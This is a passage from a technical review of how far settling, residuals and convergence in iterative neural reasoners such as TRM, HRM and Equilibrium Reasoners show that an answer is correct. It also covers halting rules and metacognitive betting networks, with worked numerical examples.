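Solved states were unstable in at least one direction, since the largest gain was above 1 at every state the researchers examined in both main networks. In solved states of the attention network, a small push in the direction of largest gain first grew about 28-fold, then shrank to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. The MLP network recovered less reliably, and the push was typically still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps.

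A small example shows how a push can grow and then vanish. In it, the answer state is a single number a, the reasoning state is a single number b, and the solution is a = b = 0. At each step, a becomes 0.2a, and b becomes 0.2b + 27a. A push of 1 on b shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. A push of 1 on a makes b jump to 27, but b then falls to 10.8, 3.2, 0.9 and 0.2 because the push on a has died away. In the real networks, the direction of largest gain also lay almost entirely in the answer state, and its effect appeared mostly in the reasoning state. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether this mechanism explains the recovery.

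On unsolved puzzles, by contrast, a random push one ten-thousandth the size of the state grew to about the size of the state itself within 16 steps. Two runs on the same puzzle that start almost identically can therefore soon diverge, and one may reach the solution long before the other.

### Stillness differs between networks and tasks

A network may also keep moving after it has the right answer. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied another recursive reasoner, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), whose state often jumps back and forth across a fixed point. When they removed this oscillation once, close to a correct solution, and then let the network continue as usual, it settled sooner and gave the same answer. Suppressing the oscillation earlier in the run made the network less accurate, so some of the movement is useful while the network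 is still searching.

Oscillation also changes how the residual relates to the distance from a fixed point. Suppose the state is at distance 1 from a fixed point. If each update multiplies that displacement by 0.95, the state moves 0.05 towards the fixed point, so the residual is 0.05. If each update multiplies it by −0.95, the state moves 1.95, to the other side of the fixed point, so the residual is 1.95. In both cases the state starts at the same distance from the fixed point and approaches it at the same rate, but the residuals differ by a factor of 39.

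Park and Rusch built a network in which certain rotations of the state cannot affect the answer, and they left those rotations out of the residual. The network was set to stop when the residual became small. It stopped on 98.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and only 0.1% of the answers it stopped on were wrong. FPRM, which has a controller that damps its movement, stopped on every puzzle and was wrong on 8.9%. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new residual. A variant that allowed only one shared rotation for the whole grid gives clearer evidence that a network can have an answer without settling. It solved 91.3% of the puzzles, but its residual never became small enough for it to stop.

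Mazes present the opposite problem. Krishna and colleagues ran a TRM on 1,000 mazes, and after 16 steps its path was invalid in only 21. In those 21, its reasoning state typically moved by 0.0019, over a thousand times the 0.0000014 typical of mazes where its path matched the expected one. Movement therefore still separated the two groups, but 0.0019 is less than a tenth of the movement on *solved* Sudokus. A threshold set on Sudoku would have accepted nearly all the invalid paths, so each task needs its own threshold.

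### Convergence and accuracy in Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang, Geng and Kolter tried to make convergence a better guide to correctness. Their Equilibrium Reasoners are networks of the TRM type, trained from random starting states and with slight noise in each update, so that right answers become attractors that the network can reach from many starting points. Training used at most 16 steps, but on a sample of 2,048 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, accuracy rose from 84.3% after 16 steps to 96.1% after 1,024, while the residual fell. The networks settled within one to five steps on easy puzzles and needed far more on the hardest.

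The residual shrinks and accuracy rises with more steps, so the two would be correlated even if the residual could not be used to tell which answers were wrong. For example, the residual might shrink equally on every puzzle while only some of the answers became correct. Testing whether the residual can be used this way requires comparing runs of the same length.

Huang and colleagues did this by running each puzzle from several random starting states and choosing the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps. For the Equilibrium Reasoner, this was more accurate than a majority vote among the answers and needed fewer restarts. The model solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme with 128 runs of 64 steps each, and 93.0% with a single 64-step run. The residual was a good guide only after suitable training. With a plain TRM, choosing the most settled run could do worse than a majority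 vote, because some runs settled on wrong answers.

Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, found a similar benefit from speed itself, although those networks used a trained output to decide when to stop. Using the answer from the first of 12 parallel runs to stop solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 91.5% for averaging the runs' predictions.

Choosing among runs is easier than recognising ignorance. The program only has to rank several attempts at one puzzle, so it needs no threshold that works for all puzzles. But it always returns an answer, even if every run is wrong. To report that it doesn't know, a system would also have to determine whether the best run is good enough.

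Huang and colleagues work out when a small residual would guarantee a right answer. Suppose that, throughout a region around a fixed point, each update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is less than 1. If the residual is R, the state is then at most R / (1 − L) from the fixed point. Suppose also that the fixed point gives the right grid, with the right digit in every cell scoring at least m more than any other, and that this lead changes by at most g per unit of distance. The answer is then right whenever

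R < (1 − L) × m / g

With L = 0.9, m = 2 and g = 4, for example, any residual below 0.05 guarantees a right answer.

The guarantee assumes that the fixed point is correct, but an observer who sees only the residual does not know whether it is. The guarantee also requires the update to shrink distances in every direction. Krishna and colleagues found that the update of an ordinary TRM stretches distances in at least one direction at every state they examined, even after the puzzle was solved. For those networks, a small residual is good evidence of a right answer only because the two usually go together in experiments.

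### Four kinds of landscape

A puzzle's *landscape* is the set of attractors the network has for it, together with their basins. Huang and colleagues ran the network on 256 puzzles from 512 random starting states and distinguished four kinds of landscape. They used these to predict whether more steps or more restarts would help. The kind of landscape also determines what a residual means.

| Attractors for the puzzle | What helps | Small residual | Large residual |
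|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Neither steps nor restarts | Wrong answer | No answer, and more time will not help |
| Some right, some wrong | Mainly restarts | Right or wrong answer | No answer yet |
| One right, hard to reach | Restarts, and sometimes more steps | Probably the right answer | No answer yet, and this run may never find it |
| One right, easy to reach | Mainly more steps | Probably the right answer | No answer yet, but more steps should find it |

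The residual is most misleading when all the attractors are wrong. The network then appears to improve as it settles, but it can never reach the right answer. When right and wrong attractors coexist, a small residual indicates that the network has reached an attractor, but not whether that attractor is right. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, report wrong fixed points in HRM.

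The training data help determine the landscape. Most mazes in a widely used dataset have several shortest paths, but the dataset marks only one as correct, so training penalises a network for finding any of the others. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on these mazes did no better with extra steps, or did slightly worse. They attribute this to several shallow, competing attractors. When they trained a network on mazes with a single shortest path, accuracy rose from 82.2% after 16 steps to 88.9% after 64.

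A single run is not enough to tell which of the four landscapes the network is in, because the residual can be small or large in any of them. If several runs settle on different grids for the same Sudoku, at least one of those grids is wrong, however small the residuals are. If they all settle on the same grid, it may be the only right attractor or the only wrong one.

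## Networks that settle on a wrong answer

Settling is good evidence of a right answer only if the network rarely settles on wrong ones. For failure to settle to be good evidence of ignorance, the network must reliably settle when it is right. Suppose a network solves 60 of 100 puzzles and settles on all 60. If it also settles on wrong answers to 5 of the other 40, 92% of its settled answers are right. If it settles on wrong answers to 36 of them, only 62.5% are right, barely more than the 60% expected without looking at the residual.

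On Sudoku, TRM came close to meeting both conditions. Other networks fail one or both, and training largely determines which.

### Wrong attractors in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM, TRM's predecessor, fails both. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu followed HRM's state through individual Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, plotted each path in two dimensions, and distinguished four modes.

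| Mode | What the state does | Does movement give the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few steps and stays there | Yes |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers around a wrong point for many steps, then leaps to the solution | Only after the leap |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high | Yes |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point that is not the solution | No |

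Ren and Liu identified the modes by eye, so the classification does not measure how common each one is.

For one puzzle, researchers mapped the region around a correct attractor and a wrong one by starting the network's state at many points between them. They found two regions with a sharp boundary. The network reached the solution in one or two steps from points nearer the correct attractor, but stayed trapped for many steps or permanently from points nearer the wrong one.

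Ren and Liu counted the conflicts in each grid, meaning digits repeated within a row, column or box. A valid grid has none. The wrong attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count, so moving from it towards the solution first added conflicts and then removed them. Like a spurious state in a Hopfield network, it was better than nearby states but still wrong. Ren and Liu caution that this does not show that HRM minimises the number of conflicts.

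### Right answers that the network abandons

On the very hard puzzles in the test set, HRM kept every solution it found. Ren and Liu then gave it much easier puzzles, made by blanking one row or one cell of a complete grid. HRM often found the right answer in its first steps and then changed it, and it remained stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. On some, it never produced the right grid even though only one digit was missing. It can fail this way because nothing in its design stops it from overwriting the digits it is given.

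Ren and Liu attribute the problem to how HRM was trained. It learned only from very hard puzzles, and the training method adjusts each step separately, as if that step had to solve the whole puzzle. The network was therefore rarely trained to leave a nearly complete grid unchanged. To fix this, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in. This eliminated both the failures on easy puzzles and the drift away from right answers.

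The easier puzzles raised HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so instability around right answers was not the main reason for its failures there. Ren and Liu consider the wrong attractors more important. To avoid these, they presented each puzzle with its digits relabelled in several ways, ran ten saved versions of the network from different points in training, and took a majority vote. Combined with the easier puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%. The vote gives the network more chances to avoid a wrong attractor, but a single run can still settle on one.

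### Training a network on its own mistakes

The clearest evidence that training determines what settling means comes from an experiment by Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*. Their network learns to recover a solution from noise. In training it receives a puzzle together with the mixture

x = (1 − t) × noise + t × solution

where t lies between 0 and 1. For each cell, it outputs a probability for every possible digit. When solving a new puzzle, it starts from pure noise and works towards t = 1.

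Like the road-tracing networks, this one takes its previous prediction as a second input, so the prediction serves as its state. The residual is the difference between the probabilities in two successive rounds.

In ordinary training, the network first makes a prediction from the mixture with the second input blank. That prediction then becomes the second input for the round in which training adjusts the weights. The mixture already contains part of the solution, which helps the network make the prediction, but this help will not be available later. Suppose that a confident "7" in the second input is right 95% of the time in training, so the network learns to keep it. If such a 7 is right only 60% of the time on new puzzles, after many rounds without help, the network will still keep it. An early mistake, fed back as the second input, then makes the network more confident in the same mistake,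 and it settles on the wrong answer.

Helbling and colleagues changed only how they filled the second input, keeping the mixture, the target and the measure of error the same. Their method, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the network's own solving procedure from a random earlier value of t up to the current one and uses the final prediction as the second input. Training now penalises the network for repeating a wrong prediction and rewards it for keeping a right one. The network also practises correcting small errors that survive several rounds, which a single prediction rarely contains.

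The solve rates in the table are averages over three training runs. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out which attributes belong to which house.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Fixed-Point Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme solved | 32.6% | 99.2% |
| Mazes with one solution solved | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Zebra puzzles solved | 36.9% | 99.9% |
| AUROC of the residual, Sudoku-Extreme | 0.50 | 1.00 |

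After ordinary training, the residual did not indicate which Sudoku answers were right. Extra rounds shrank it while the error, measured against the true solution, grew, so the network was settling more firmly on wrong grids. After Fixed-Point Forcing, extra rounds reduced the error as well, and a small residual almost always accompanied a right answer. Both networks have the same design, so design alone does not determine whether settling is a useful signal.

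### How much evidence supports the perfect score

The AUROC after ordinary training rests on much more evidence than the AUROC after Fixed-Point Forcing. After ordinary training, the network failed on about 674 of the 1,000 test puzzles, enough to put the chance-level figure within about 0.04 of its true value. After Fixed-Point Forcing, it failed on only about eight. Helbling and colleagues do not state how many rounds the network had run when they measured the AUROC. If they measured it early, there may have been more failures.

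If there were only eight failures, a single one that had settled as firmly as a typical solution would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.94. Apparently there was none. But even if 31% of this network's failures were settled mistakes, a sample of eight failures would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that settled mistakes became rare, probably fewer than three in every thousand puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence that the network's remaining failures almost never settle.

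The perfect score of 1.00 was also measured on puzzles the network rarely gets wrong. Withholding every unsettled answer would remove an error rate of only 0.8%. The signal would be more useful on harder or less familiar puzzles, where the network fails more often, but the score was not measured on those.

An earlier version of the paper tested stability on many more wrong answers. The researchers added noise to a finished grid, had the network solve it again, and measured how closely the result matched the original. This separated true solutions from wrong grids with an AUROC close to 1.0, even for a network that had trained only on easier Sudokus and solved just 10.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in a single attempt. However, the researchers had included the true solution among the candidates, so the test shows only that the network could recognise a right answer when given one.

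The disturbance test measures something the residual does not, because a state that is nearly motionless on a wrong grid may still not return to that grid after a disturbance. The two versions of the paper use networks that differ in size and training, so comparing their AUROC figures does not show how much better the disturbance test would do on the same network.

### When further updates cannot change the answer

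Someone who watches a network settle may want to know whether it is safe to stop. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition under which it is. Write δ_t for the length of update t, and R_t for the total length of that update and all later ones:

R_t = δ_t + δ_(t+1) + δ_(t+2) + …

The *margin* μ is the distance the state can move in any direction before the readout gives a different answer. If R_t < μ, the answer can never change again, because the state can't end up further from its present position than the length of the path it has left to travel.

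For example, suppose the next update has length 0.01 and each later update is 0.9 times as long as the one before. The remaining path has length 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which is less than a margin of 0.5, so the answer is final. If the ratio is 0.99 instead, the remaining path has length 1, which exceeds the margin, so the condition no longer guarantees that the answer is final.

Small updates don't show that a network has settled if they shrink too slowly. If update n has length 1/n, the residual falls to 0.01 at update 100, but the state moves about 4.6 units further by update 10,000, and the total distance grows without limit. An answer can also stay the same for a long time while the state moves steadily towards a boundary where the answer changes. If each update has length 0.01 and the boundary is 10 units away, the answer changes only after 1,000 updates. An observer cannot measure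 the remaining path directly and has to assume that the updates will keep shrinking as they have so far.

The condition for settling does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a network that meets it will keep a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. An engineer can use the condition to tell when more computation is pointless, but not whether to trust the result.

### Settling without learning the task

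Viakhirev and colleagues trained many small networks on Sudoku, on addition, and on finding which points of a graph can be reached from a given starting point. They trained the networks with 16 updates and tested them with up to 128. Of the 164 networks that had learned their task, 17 settled and 147 hovered or drifted. None of the networks that settled lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy through the extra updates, while more than a quarter of the others lost over ten points.

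Penalising the length of the last update during training made some networks settle. In one simple network that learned addition, the penalty raised accuracy from 12% to 88% on sums harder than those in training, and extra updates no longer made its answers worse. Removing the penalty from another design made it drift, and its accuracy on harder Sudokus fell from 34% to 3%.

A network can learn to settle without learning the task. Viakhirev and colleagues built a version of their Sudoku network without the part that passes information along rows, columns and boxes. Of all the versions, this one pulled its state towards a fixed point most strongly, but it solved no puzzles. In another version, they made the penalty on movement 20 times as heavy as usual. That network settled firmly and solved its training puzzles perfectly, but it solved none of the harder ones.

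A penalty on movement and Fixed-Point Forcing can both make a network settle. The movement penalty discourages the network from leaving any state, right or wrong, and relies on the rest of the training to make the resting state right. Fixed-Point Forcing penalises the network for staying at its own wrong answers, which directly trains it to leave them.

Networks that settled without learning tended to contract at almost the same rate in every direction measured, while those that had learned a procedure contracted quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Among networks that settled, this difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87. The measure describes a whole network, so it cannot identify individual wrong answers. There were also exceptions on the graph task, where some successful networks contracted fairly evenly.

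A predictor that combined five measurements of the state's path distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 on Sudoku and 0.91 on the graph task. When the answer was right, the state took a shorter path and settled more completely. In a separate analysis, Viakhirev and colleagues found a clear difference between right and wrong answers in networks that settled, but none in networks that hovered. The state's path is therefore informative only in some networks, even among those that perform the same task.

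### A frozen answer over a moving state

The same measurements can be applied to Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion weights that runs one block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token (a word or part of a word). Viakhirev and colleagues followed its state for 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task, and it did not settle for any of them. The updates to the state did not shrink, even though the token the model would have produced soon stopped changing.

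In this model, a constant answer did not show that the computation had finished. The answer stopped changing after a median of 12 updates on problems with one-, two- and four-digit numbers and 10 on problems with three-digit numbers, so larger numbers did not take the model longer. Among questions of similar difficulty, right answers stopped changing no earlier or later than wrong ones. In a test that involved carrying digits, accuracy fell from 69% after 8 updates to zero after 32 or more, when the model gave the same wrong token for every input.

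Someone who stopped the model once its answer had stayed constant for a while would therefore sometimes get a wrong answer. They could have seen from the movement of the state that the condition for a final answer was not met. But the state moved in the same way for every token, so they could not have used its movement to tell which answers were wrong.

### Update counts that ignore the question

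Settling time can also be uninformative because the updates contribute nothing to the answer. Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, studied an *equilibrium model*, in which a solving program searches for a fixed point and a readout turns the result into an answer. A small network sets the starting state. The task was to decide whether one point in a random network of 16 points could be reached from another within a given number of links, up to eight. The true distance between the two points measures difficulty objectively.

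If harder questions needed more computation, the number of updates would rise with this distance, but the correlation was only 0.009. In 99.9% of runs, the model continued to the limit of 300 updates, even though its state moved less than a millionth of a unit from where it started. The update count alone would therefore suggest that almost every question needed the maximum computation, when the state had effectively settled from the start.

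Singh then skipped the solver and gave its starting state straight to the readout. Accuracy stayed at 61.8%, and a version without a solver reached 61.5%. The readout also received the question directly and could fit the training data from the question alone, so training didn't require the solver to do anything. When Singh retrained the model with random noise added to the starting state, the solver stayed at the noisy state and the readout learned to ignore that state.

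In one run on a second task, judging whether a statement follows from a set of facts, the state did move, travelling 171 units without reaching a fixed point. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.2% when Singh deleted the solver's output. Singh limits the conclusion to this design and these two tasks, both of which a simple network could handle equally well without iteration.

When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the part of their network that supplies the problem again before each update, the answer stopped changing after two updates on every problem, easy or hard, and accuracy was zero. If a network takes the same number of updates to settle on every problem, whether that number is high or low, the repeated updates may not be helping to solve the problems.

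### Right answers from a state that keeps moving

A network can also give reliable answers without settling. An Equilibrium Reasoner's state sometimes circles within a bounded region, and its answer alternates between right and wrong. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) proposed averaging the readout's scores over all the states the network has visited. If the state keeps returning to the same places in the same proportions, the average approaches a fixed value even though the state keeps moving.

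Suppose the network alternates between two states. In the first, the readout scores 7 ahead of 4 by three points. In the second, it scores 4 ahead of 7 by one point. If the answer is read from the latest state, it switches between 7 and 4, but the average puts 7 ahead by one point, so the answer stays at 7.

Inui and colleagues tried this both by retraining only the readout of an existing network and by training new networks with averaging from the start. They counted a run as settled if the residual stayed below 5% of the state's size for the last 64 updates. The table shows how many runs were still moving and how often the answers stayed right or wrong throughout those 64 updates.

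| Network and task | Still moving | Settled: steadily right | Moving: steadily right | Moving: steadily wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoner, Sudoku | 4.1% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Same, with retrained averaging readout | 4.1% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 79.7% |
| New network trained with averaging, Sudoku | 50.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, mazes | 14.7% | 98.5% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
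| New network trained with averaging, mazes | 50.8% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 2.1% |

For the original Equilibrium Reasoner, settling was an excellent signal of a right answer on Sudoku. Every settled answer was right, and hardly any unsettled ones were. Settling was nearly useless as a signal for the new networks, which had a slightly smaller state. About half of their answers were unsettled, and almost all of those were right, so a rule that withheld unsettled answers would have rejected mostly right ones. The smaller state does not explain this, because a network of the same size trained in the usual way kept moving on only 4.5% of Sudokus. Averaging removes the need for a right answer to be a fixed point, so training no longer reliably makes it one. The table gives averages over three training runs, which differed greatly in how often the network kept moving.

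The second row shows that retraining the readout creates a different danger, even though it leaves the state's movements unchanged. Before retraining, 96.4% of the moving runs kept changing their answers, which would have alerted anyone watching the answers. After retraining, most of those runs gave one constant, wrong answer, so the warning was visible only in the state.

### Steady answers on unfamiliar mazes

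Inui and colleagues also tested a network trained on small mazes with only one way out of the start. It solved every test maze of that kind, including ones about ten times as wide. They then gave it mazes with two or three ways out of the start and compared its answers over the last 101 of 5,000 updates.

| Ways out of the start | Readout | Steadily right | Steadily wrong | Changing | Share of steady answers that were right |
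|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Latest state | 76.6% | 17.3% | 6.1% | 82% |
| 2 | Average | 84.5% | 15.1% | 0.4% | 85% |
| 3 | Latest state | 25.3% | 57.9% | 16.8% | 30% |
| 3 | Average | 28.4% | 70.2% | 1.4% | 29% |

A steady answer was always right for mazes with one way out and usually wrong for mazes with three. Only 95 mazes had three ways out, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Training can therefore make a steady answer a reliable sign of a correct one on familiar inputs but not on slightly altered ones, even when a person would barely notice the change. The figures cover only the network's answers, so they do not show in how many of the wrong runs its internal state had also stopped changing.

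### How to test a given network

When a network settles on an answer, that is evidence it knows the answer only if training has made wrong states unstable. Neither the network's design nor its overall accuracy guarantees this, so anyone who wants to rely on settling time has to test the particular network.

A sensible first check is whether the updates do anything. Singh recommends skipping them and giving the starting state directly to the readout. If accuracy does not change, neither the residual nor the settling time can reflect work on the answer. Deleting the module's output instead is misleading, because it also removes whatever information the starting state carried. In Singh's runs, deletion changed accuracy by 0 to 44 percentage points, although the solver contributed nothing in most of those runs.

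Next, the engineer can run the network on problems with known answers, all for the same number of updates, and compare the residuals of right and wrong answers. The number of wrong answers, or failures, matters more than the number of problems. If none of n failures has settled, the true share of failures that settle could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a share above 1% takes around 300 failures. If the network is very accurate, the engineer can get enough failures by stopping it earlier or by choosing harder problems, as long as those problems resemble the ones people will use it for.

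A more direct test is to restart the network from its own wrong final states. The engineer can disturb each state slightly, let the network continue, and count how often it returns to the same mistake. Repeating this with right answers shows how often the network keeps them. The test on right answers should include nearly finished problems, since HRM was stable on hard puzzles it had solved but unstable on trivial ones.

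All of this has to be repeated for each kind of input the network will receive. If the maze network had been tested only on mazes with one way out of the start, it would have passed, and its steady answers would have seemed completely trustworthy.

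## Giving a system access to its own signals

An engineer can record a network's settling time and withhold the slow answers. This filter is useful, but it doesn't change the answers the network produces. A second network, a stopping rule, or a monitor built partly from explicit rules can give the system itself access to the signal.

### Networks that bet on their own answers

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Maria and "wife", it had to name the other person, Roberto. Some of its internal units came to respond to a person's nationality, although the input never stated it. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) uses this example to show how knowledge can be in a network but not for it. The network's sensitivity to nationality helps it complete family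 relationships, but it cannot use that sensitivity for anything else.

Their remedy is a second network that takes the first one's internal state as its input. They first tested whether that state is orderly enough to learn from. A task network had 20 inputs for the shape of a digit, 5 internal units and 10 outputs, one per digit. A second network received only the 5 internal values and had to reproduce the activity of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 rounds of training, its error had fallen by a larger proportion than the task network's. Another network could therefore learn from the internal state before the task network performed well.

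In the next simulation, the task network identified digits from the seven segments of a digital watch display. The second network received the task network's 100 internal values and placed either a high or a low bet. It was trained to bet high when the task network's answer was right and low when it was wrong. Early in training, the task network was nearly always wrong and the second network mostly bet low. After about 40 rounds, when half the answers were right, the bets were no better than chance. Later, the task network was mostly right and the bets were mostly high.

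This is weak evidence that the system knows when it does not know an answer. A program that ignored the task network and always bet low would win 90% of its bets while the task network was right 10% of the time, and one that always bet high would do equally well once the task network was right 90% of the time. A constant bet does no better than chance only when half the answers are right, and at that point the betting network had not learned to do better. The published averages do not show whether the betting network later learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

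In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) gave the betting network a more informative input. In two of their three simulations, the task network is an *autoassociator*, which learns to reproduce its input. A comparator subtracts each output from the corresponding input, and the betting network uses a weighted sum of these differences to choose its bet.

The simulations follow experiments in which people bet on their own decisions. One participant had blindsight, so he could often locate objects he was not aware of seeing. He located 74% of faint stimuli correctly but rarely bet high on them. To imitate this, the researchers trained 15 networks on a set of patterns and tested them on the same patterns, with and without added noise.

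Another simulation used letter strings that follow an artificial grammar. The betting network first practised on random patterns, half of which the task network had learned. The researchers then reset the task network, froze the betting network, and trained the task network on the grammar for a short or a long time. In the table, a good bet is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one. The last three columns are calculated from the counts that Pasquali and colleagues published.

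| Test | Answers right | Good bets | Right after a high bet | Right after a low bet | AUROC of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns without added noise | 80% | 66% | 92% | 66% | 0.70 |
| Patterns with added noise | 78.5% | 48.5% | 94% | 72% | 0.64 |
| Grammar, short training | 72% | 56% | 81% | 65% | 0.60 |
| Grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 99% | 96% | 0.70 |

Pasquali and colleagues stress that noise hardly reduced accuracy but reduced the bets to chance level, as in blindsight. However, the share of good bets depends on how readily the network bets high, as well as on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. With noise, the network bet high on 31% of trials instead of 55%. Since most of its answers were still right, most of the additional low bets were bad. The AUROC fell only from 0.70 to 0.64, so the network kept much of its signal and bet high less readily.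 Always betting high would have produced more good bets than the network made in any row of the table.

The grammar results are better evidence of access, because the betting network had never been trained on those strings. It had learned to assess the mismatch between input and output, and this carried over to the new strings.

### The case for a separate route

Many models of confidence derive the answer and the confidence from the same quantity. If a single number represents the evidence for "left" or "right", its sign gives the answer and its distance from zero gives the confidence. Strong but misleading evidence then always produces a confident mistake. Pasquali and colleagues argue that a betting network needs a route to the task network's state that is separate from the one that produces the answer. Their comparator measures how well input and output agree, and this agreement can be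 poor even when the signal is strong. They also credit this separation for the betting network's ability to judge unfamiliar tasks.

The third simulation by Pasquali and colleagues lacks such a route. The task network chooses between four decks of cards, and the betting network reads the task network's internal units while both are still learning. When the betting network learned slowly, the choices improved well before the bets did. The researchers conclude that this arrangement does not represent accuracy as such, and that the knowledge stays in the system without being available to it.

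If an engineer fed the autoassociator's output back in as its next input, as in an iterative network, the comparator's difference between input and output would be the residual. The betting network in effect learns to bet from a one-step residual, so it fails in the same cases as the residual. A Hopfield network reproduces an equal mixture of three stored patterns exactly, so a comparator would find no difference and the betting network would bet high on a pattern the Hopfield network never stored.

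One can object that a betting network is only one more classifier. Cleeremans and colleagues raise a version of this objection, asking why a representation of a representation should be conscious if an ordinary representation is not. They answer that a representation of a representation gives the agent information about its own internal states, and they do not claim that their networks are conscious.

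Known ignorance in the procedural sense does not require consciousness, so the objection matters less here. A betting network is a classifier, like the probes that researchers train on the internal states of language models. The sensor that cuts the fuel to an overheating engine is also a classifier. The classifier must read the system's state, and something must depend on its output. The simulations meet the first condition because the bet depends on the task network's state. They only partly meet the second because the task network gives the same answer whether the bet is high or low. Pasquali and colleagues expect that such networks could also control the processes they monitor, but they did not test this.

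### MAPS

A more recent design, the Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Learning (MAPS), uses errors in the bets to adjust the task network's weights during training. Vargas Mazuera (2025) describes it in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*. MAPS also adds a *cascade*, in which the task network's activity builds up over 50 small steps. The table gives results averaged over 500 runs per setting on new versions of the pattern and grammar tasks.

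| Task | Plain network | With betting network | With cascade | MAPS (both) | Accuracy of MAPS's bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 95% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Grammar, long training | 63% | 64% | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| Grammar, short training | 54% | 57% | 61% | 62% | 82% |

The cascade accounts for most of the improvement in the answers. The betting network alone made a statistically significant difference only after short training on the grammar. The bets were far more accurate than those of networks without a trained betting network, but that is a low standard. If a good bet is defined as in the 2010 simulations, always betting high would win 97%, 66% and 62% of the time. MAPS beat that only in the last row, by 20 percentage points.

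Vargas Mazuera also tested MAPS on five simplified Atari games, with three runs per setting. The betting network learned to bet high when the latest reward exceeded a running average. This trains it to detect when play is going better than usual, not whether the next move is right. In Seaquest, MAPS scored 3.06 on average and the plain network 1.21. Adding either component alone brought no gain. In Space Invaders, MAPS scored 26.8, the cascade alone 29.6, and an established rival method 59.3.

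The thesis reports that MAPS outperformed this rival in all five games, but it bases this on t-scores, which also depend on how much the runs vary. The rival earned higher average scores in Breakout and Space Invaders. The cascade's role in these games is also unclear because, according to the thesis's equations, every step receives the same input and the first step already produces the full activity. The other 49 steps would therefore change nothing unless the computation included some randomness.

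In tests with several agents, MAPS significantly outscored the plain network in two of four games. A shorter paper on MAPS in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) mentions strong performance in the game Territory Inside Out, but in the thesis MAPS scored 48.5 in that game and the plain network scored 57.9.

The betting network adds only about 1 to 2% to the number of weights. Its bets influence what the task network learns but don't change what the system does at the time, so a low bet never makes MAPS withhold an answer or ask for help.

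### Learning when to stop

A halting rule changes what the system does while it is computing an answer. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) added a *halting unit* that takes the network's state after every update and produces a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99. Its answer is the average of the outputs after each update, weighted by the halting numbers, with the last weight set so that the weights add up to 1.

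Suppose the halting unit gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The sum after three updates is 0.6, so the network continues. After four it is 1.2, so the network stops, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training minimises

error + τ × (number of updates + last weight)

where τ is the price of time. Here the expression in brackets is 4.4. Without this penalty, the network would tend to run for as long as it could. Graves had to choose τ by hand, and the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to it.

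In one test, the network received 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to decide whether the number of 1s was odd. With a single update, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a halting unit and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. When the penalty was low, networks that solved the task differed widely in how many updates they took, so the count depended on the training run as well as on the question. On Wikipedia text, the network used more updates where the next character was harder to predict, such as at the ends of sentences, but this did not improve its predictions much.

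Such a unit has access to the network's state, but training teaches it to estimate whether more computation will reduce the error enough to justify the penalty for each update. Suppose that penalty is 0.01. On a hard question that the network can solve, ten updates might reduce the expected error from 0.5 to 0.1, which outweighs their total penalty of 0.1. On a question it cannot answer, the expected error stays at 0.5 however long it runs, so the best policy is to stop at once. The network would then stop early both on the easiest questions and on those it cannot answer. The halting unit can therefore work perfectly without distinguishing whether the network has found the answer or never will.

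Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the halting unit of TRM, the recursive puzzle solver, to predict whether the current grid was correct, so its output is a confidence estimate. But TRM normally doesn't use this unit when solving new puzzles and instead runs for all 16 steps.

### Stopping when the state converges

A system can instead stop when its residual is small, which requires no trained halting unit. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built this rule into FPRM, the recursive reasoner whose state often jumps back and forth across a fixed point. Its residual is the largest change in any part of the state, divided by the largest value in the new state. In their halting tests, they counted a run as finished when the residual fell below 0.1.

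To damp the jumps, a controller shortens the steps whenever the residual stops improving:

new state = η × (proposed state) + (1 − η) × (current state)

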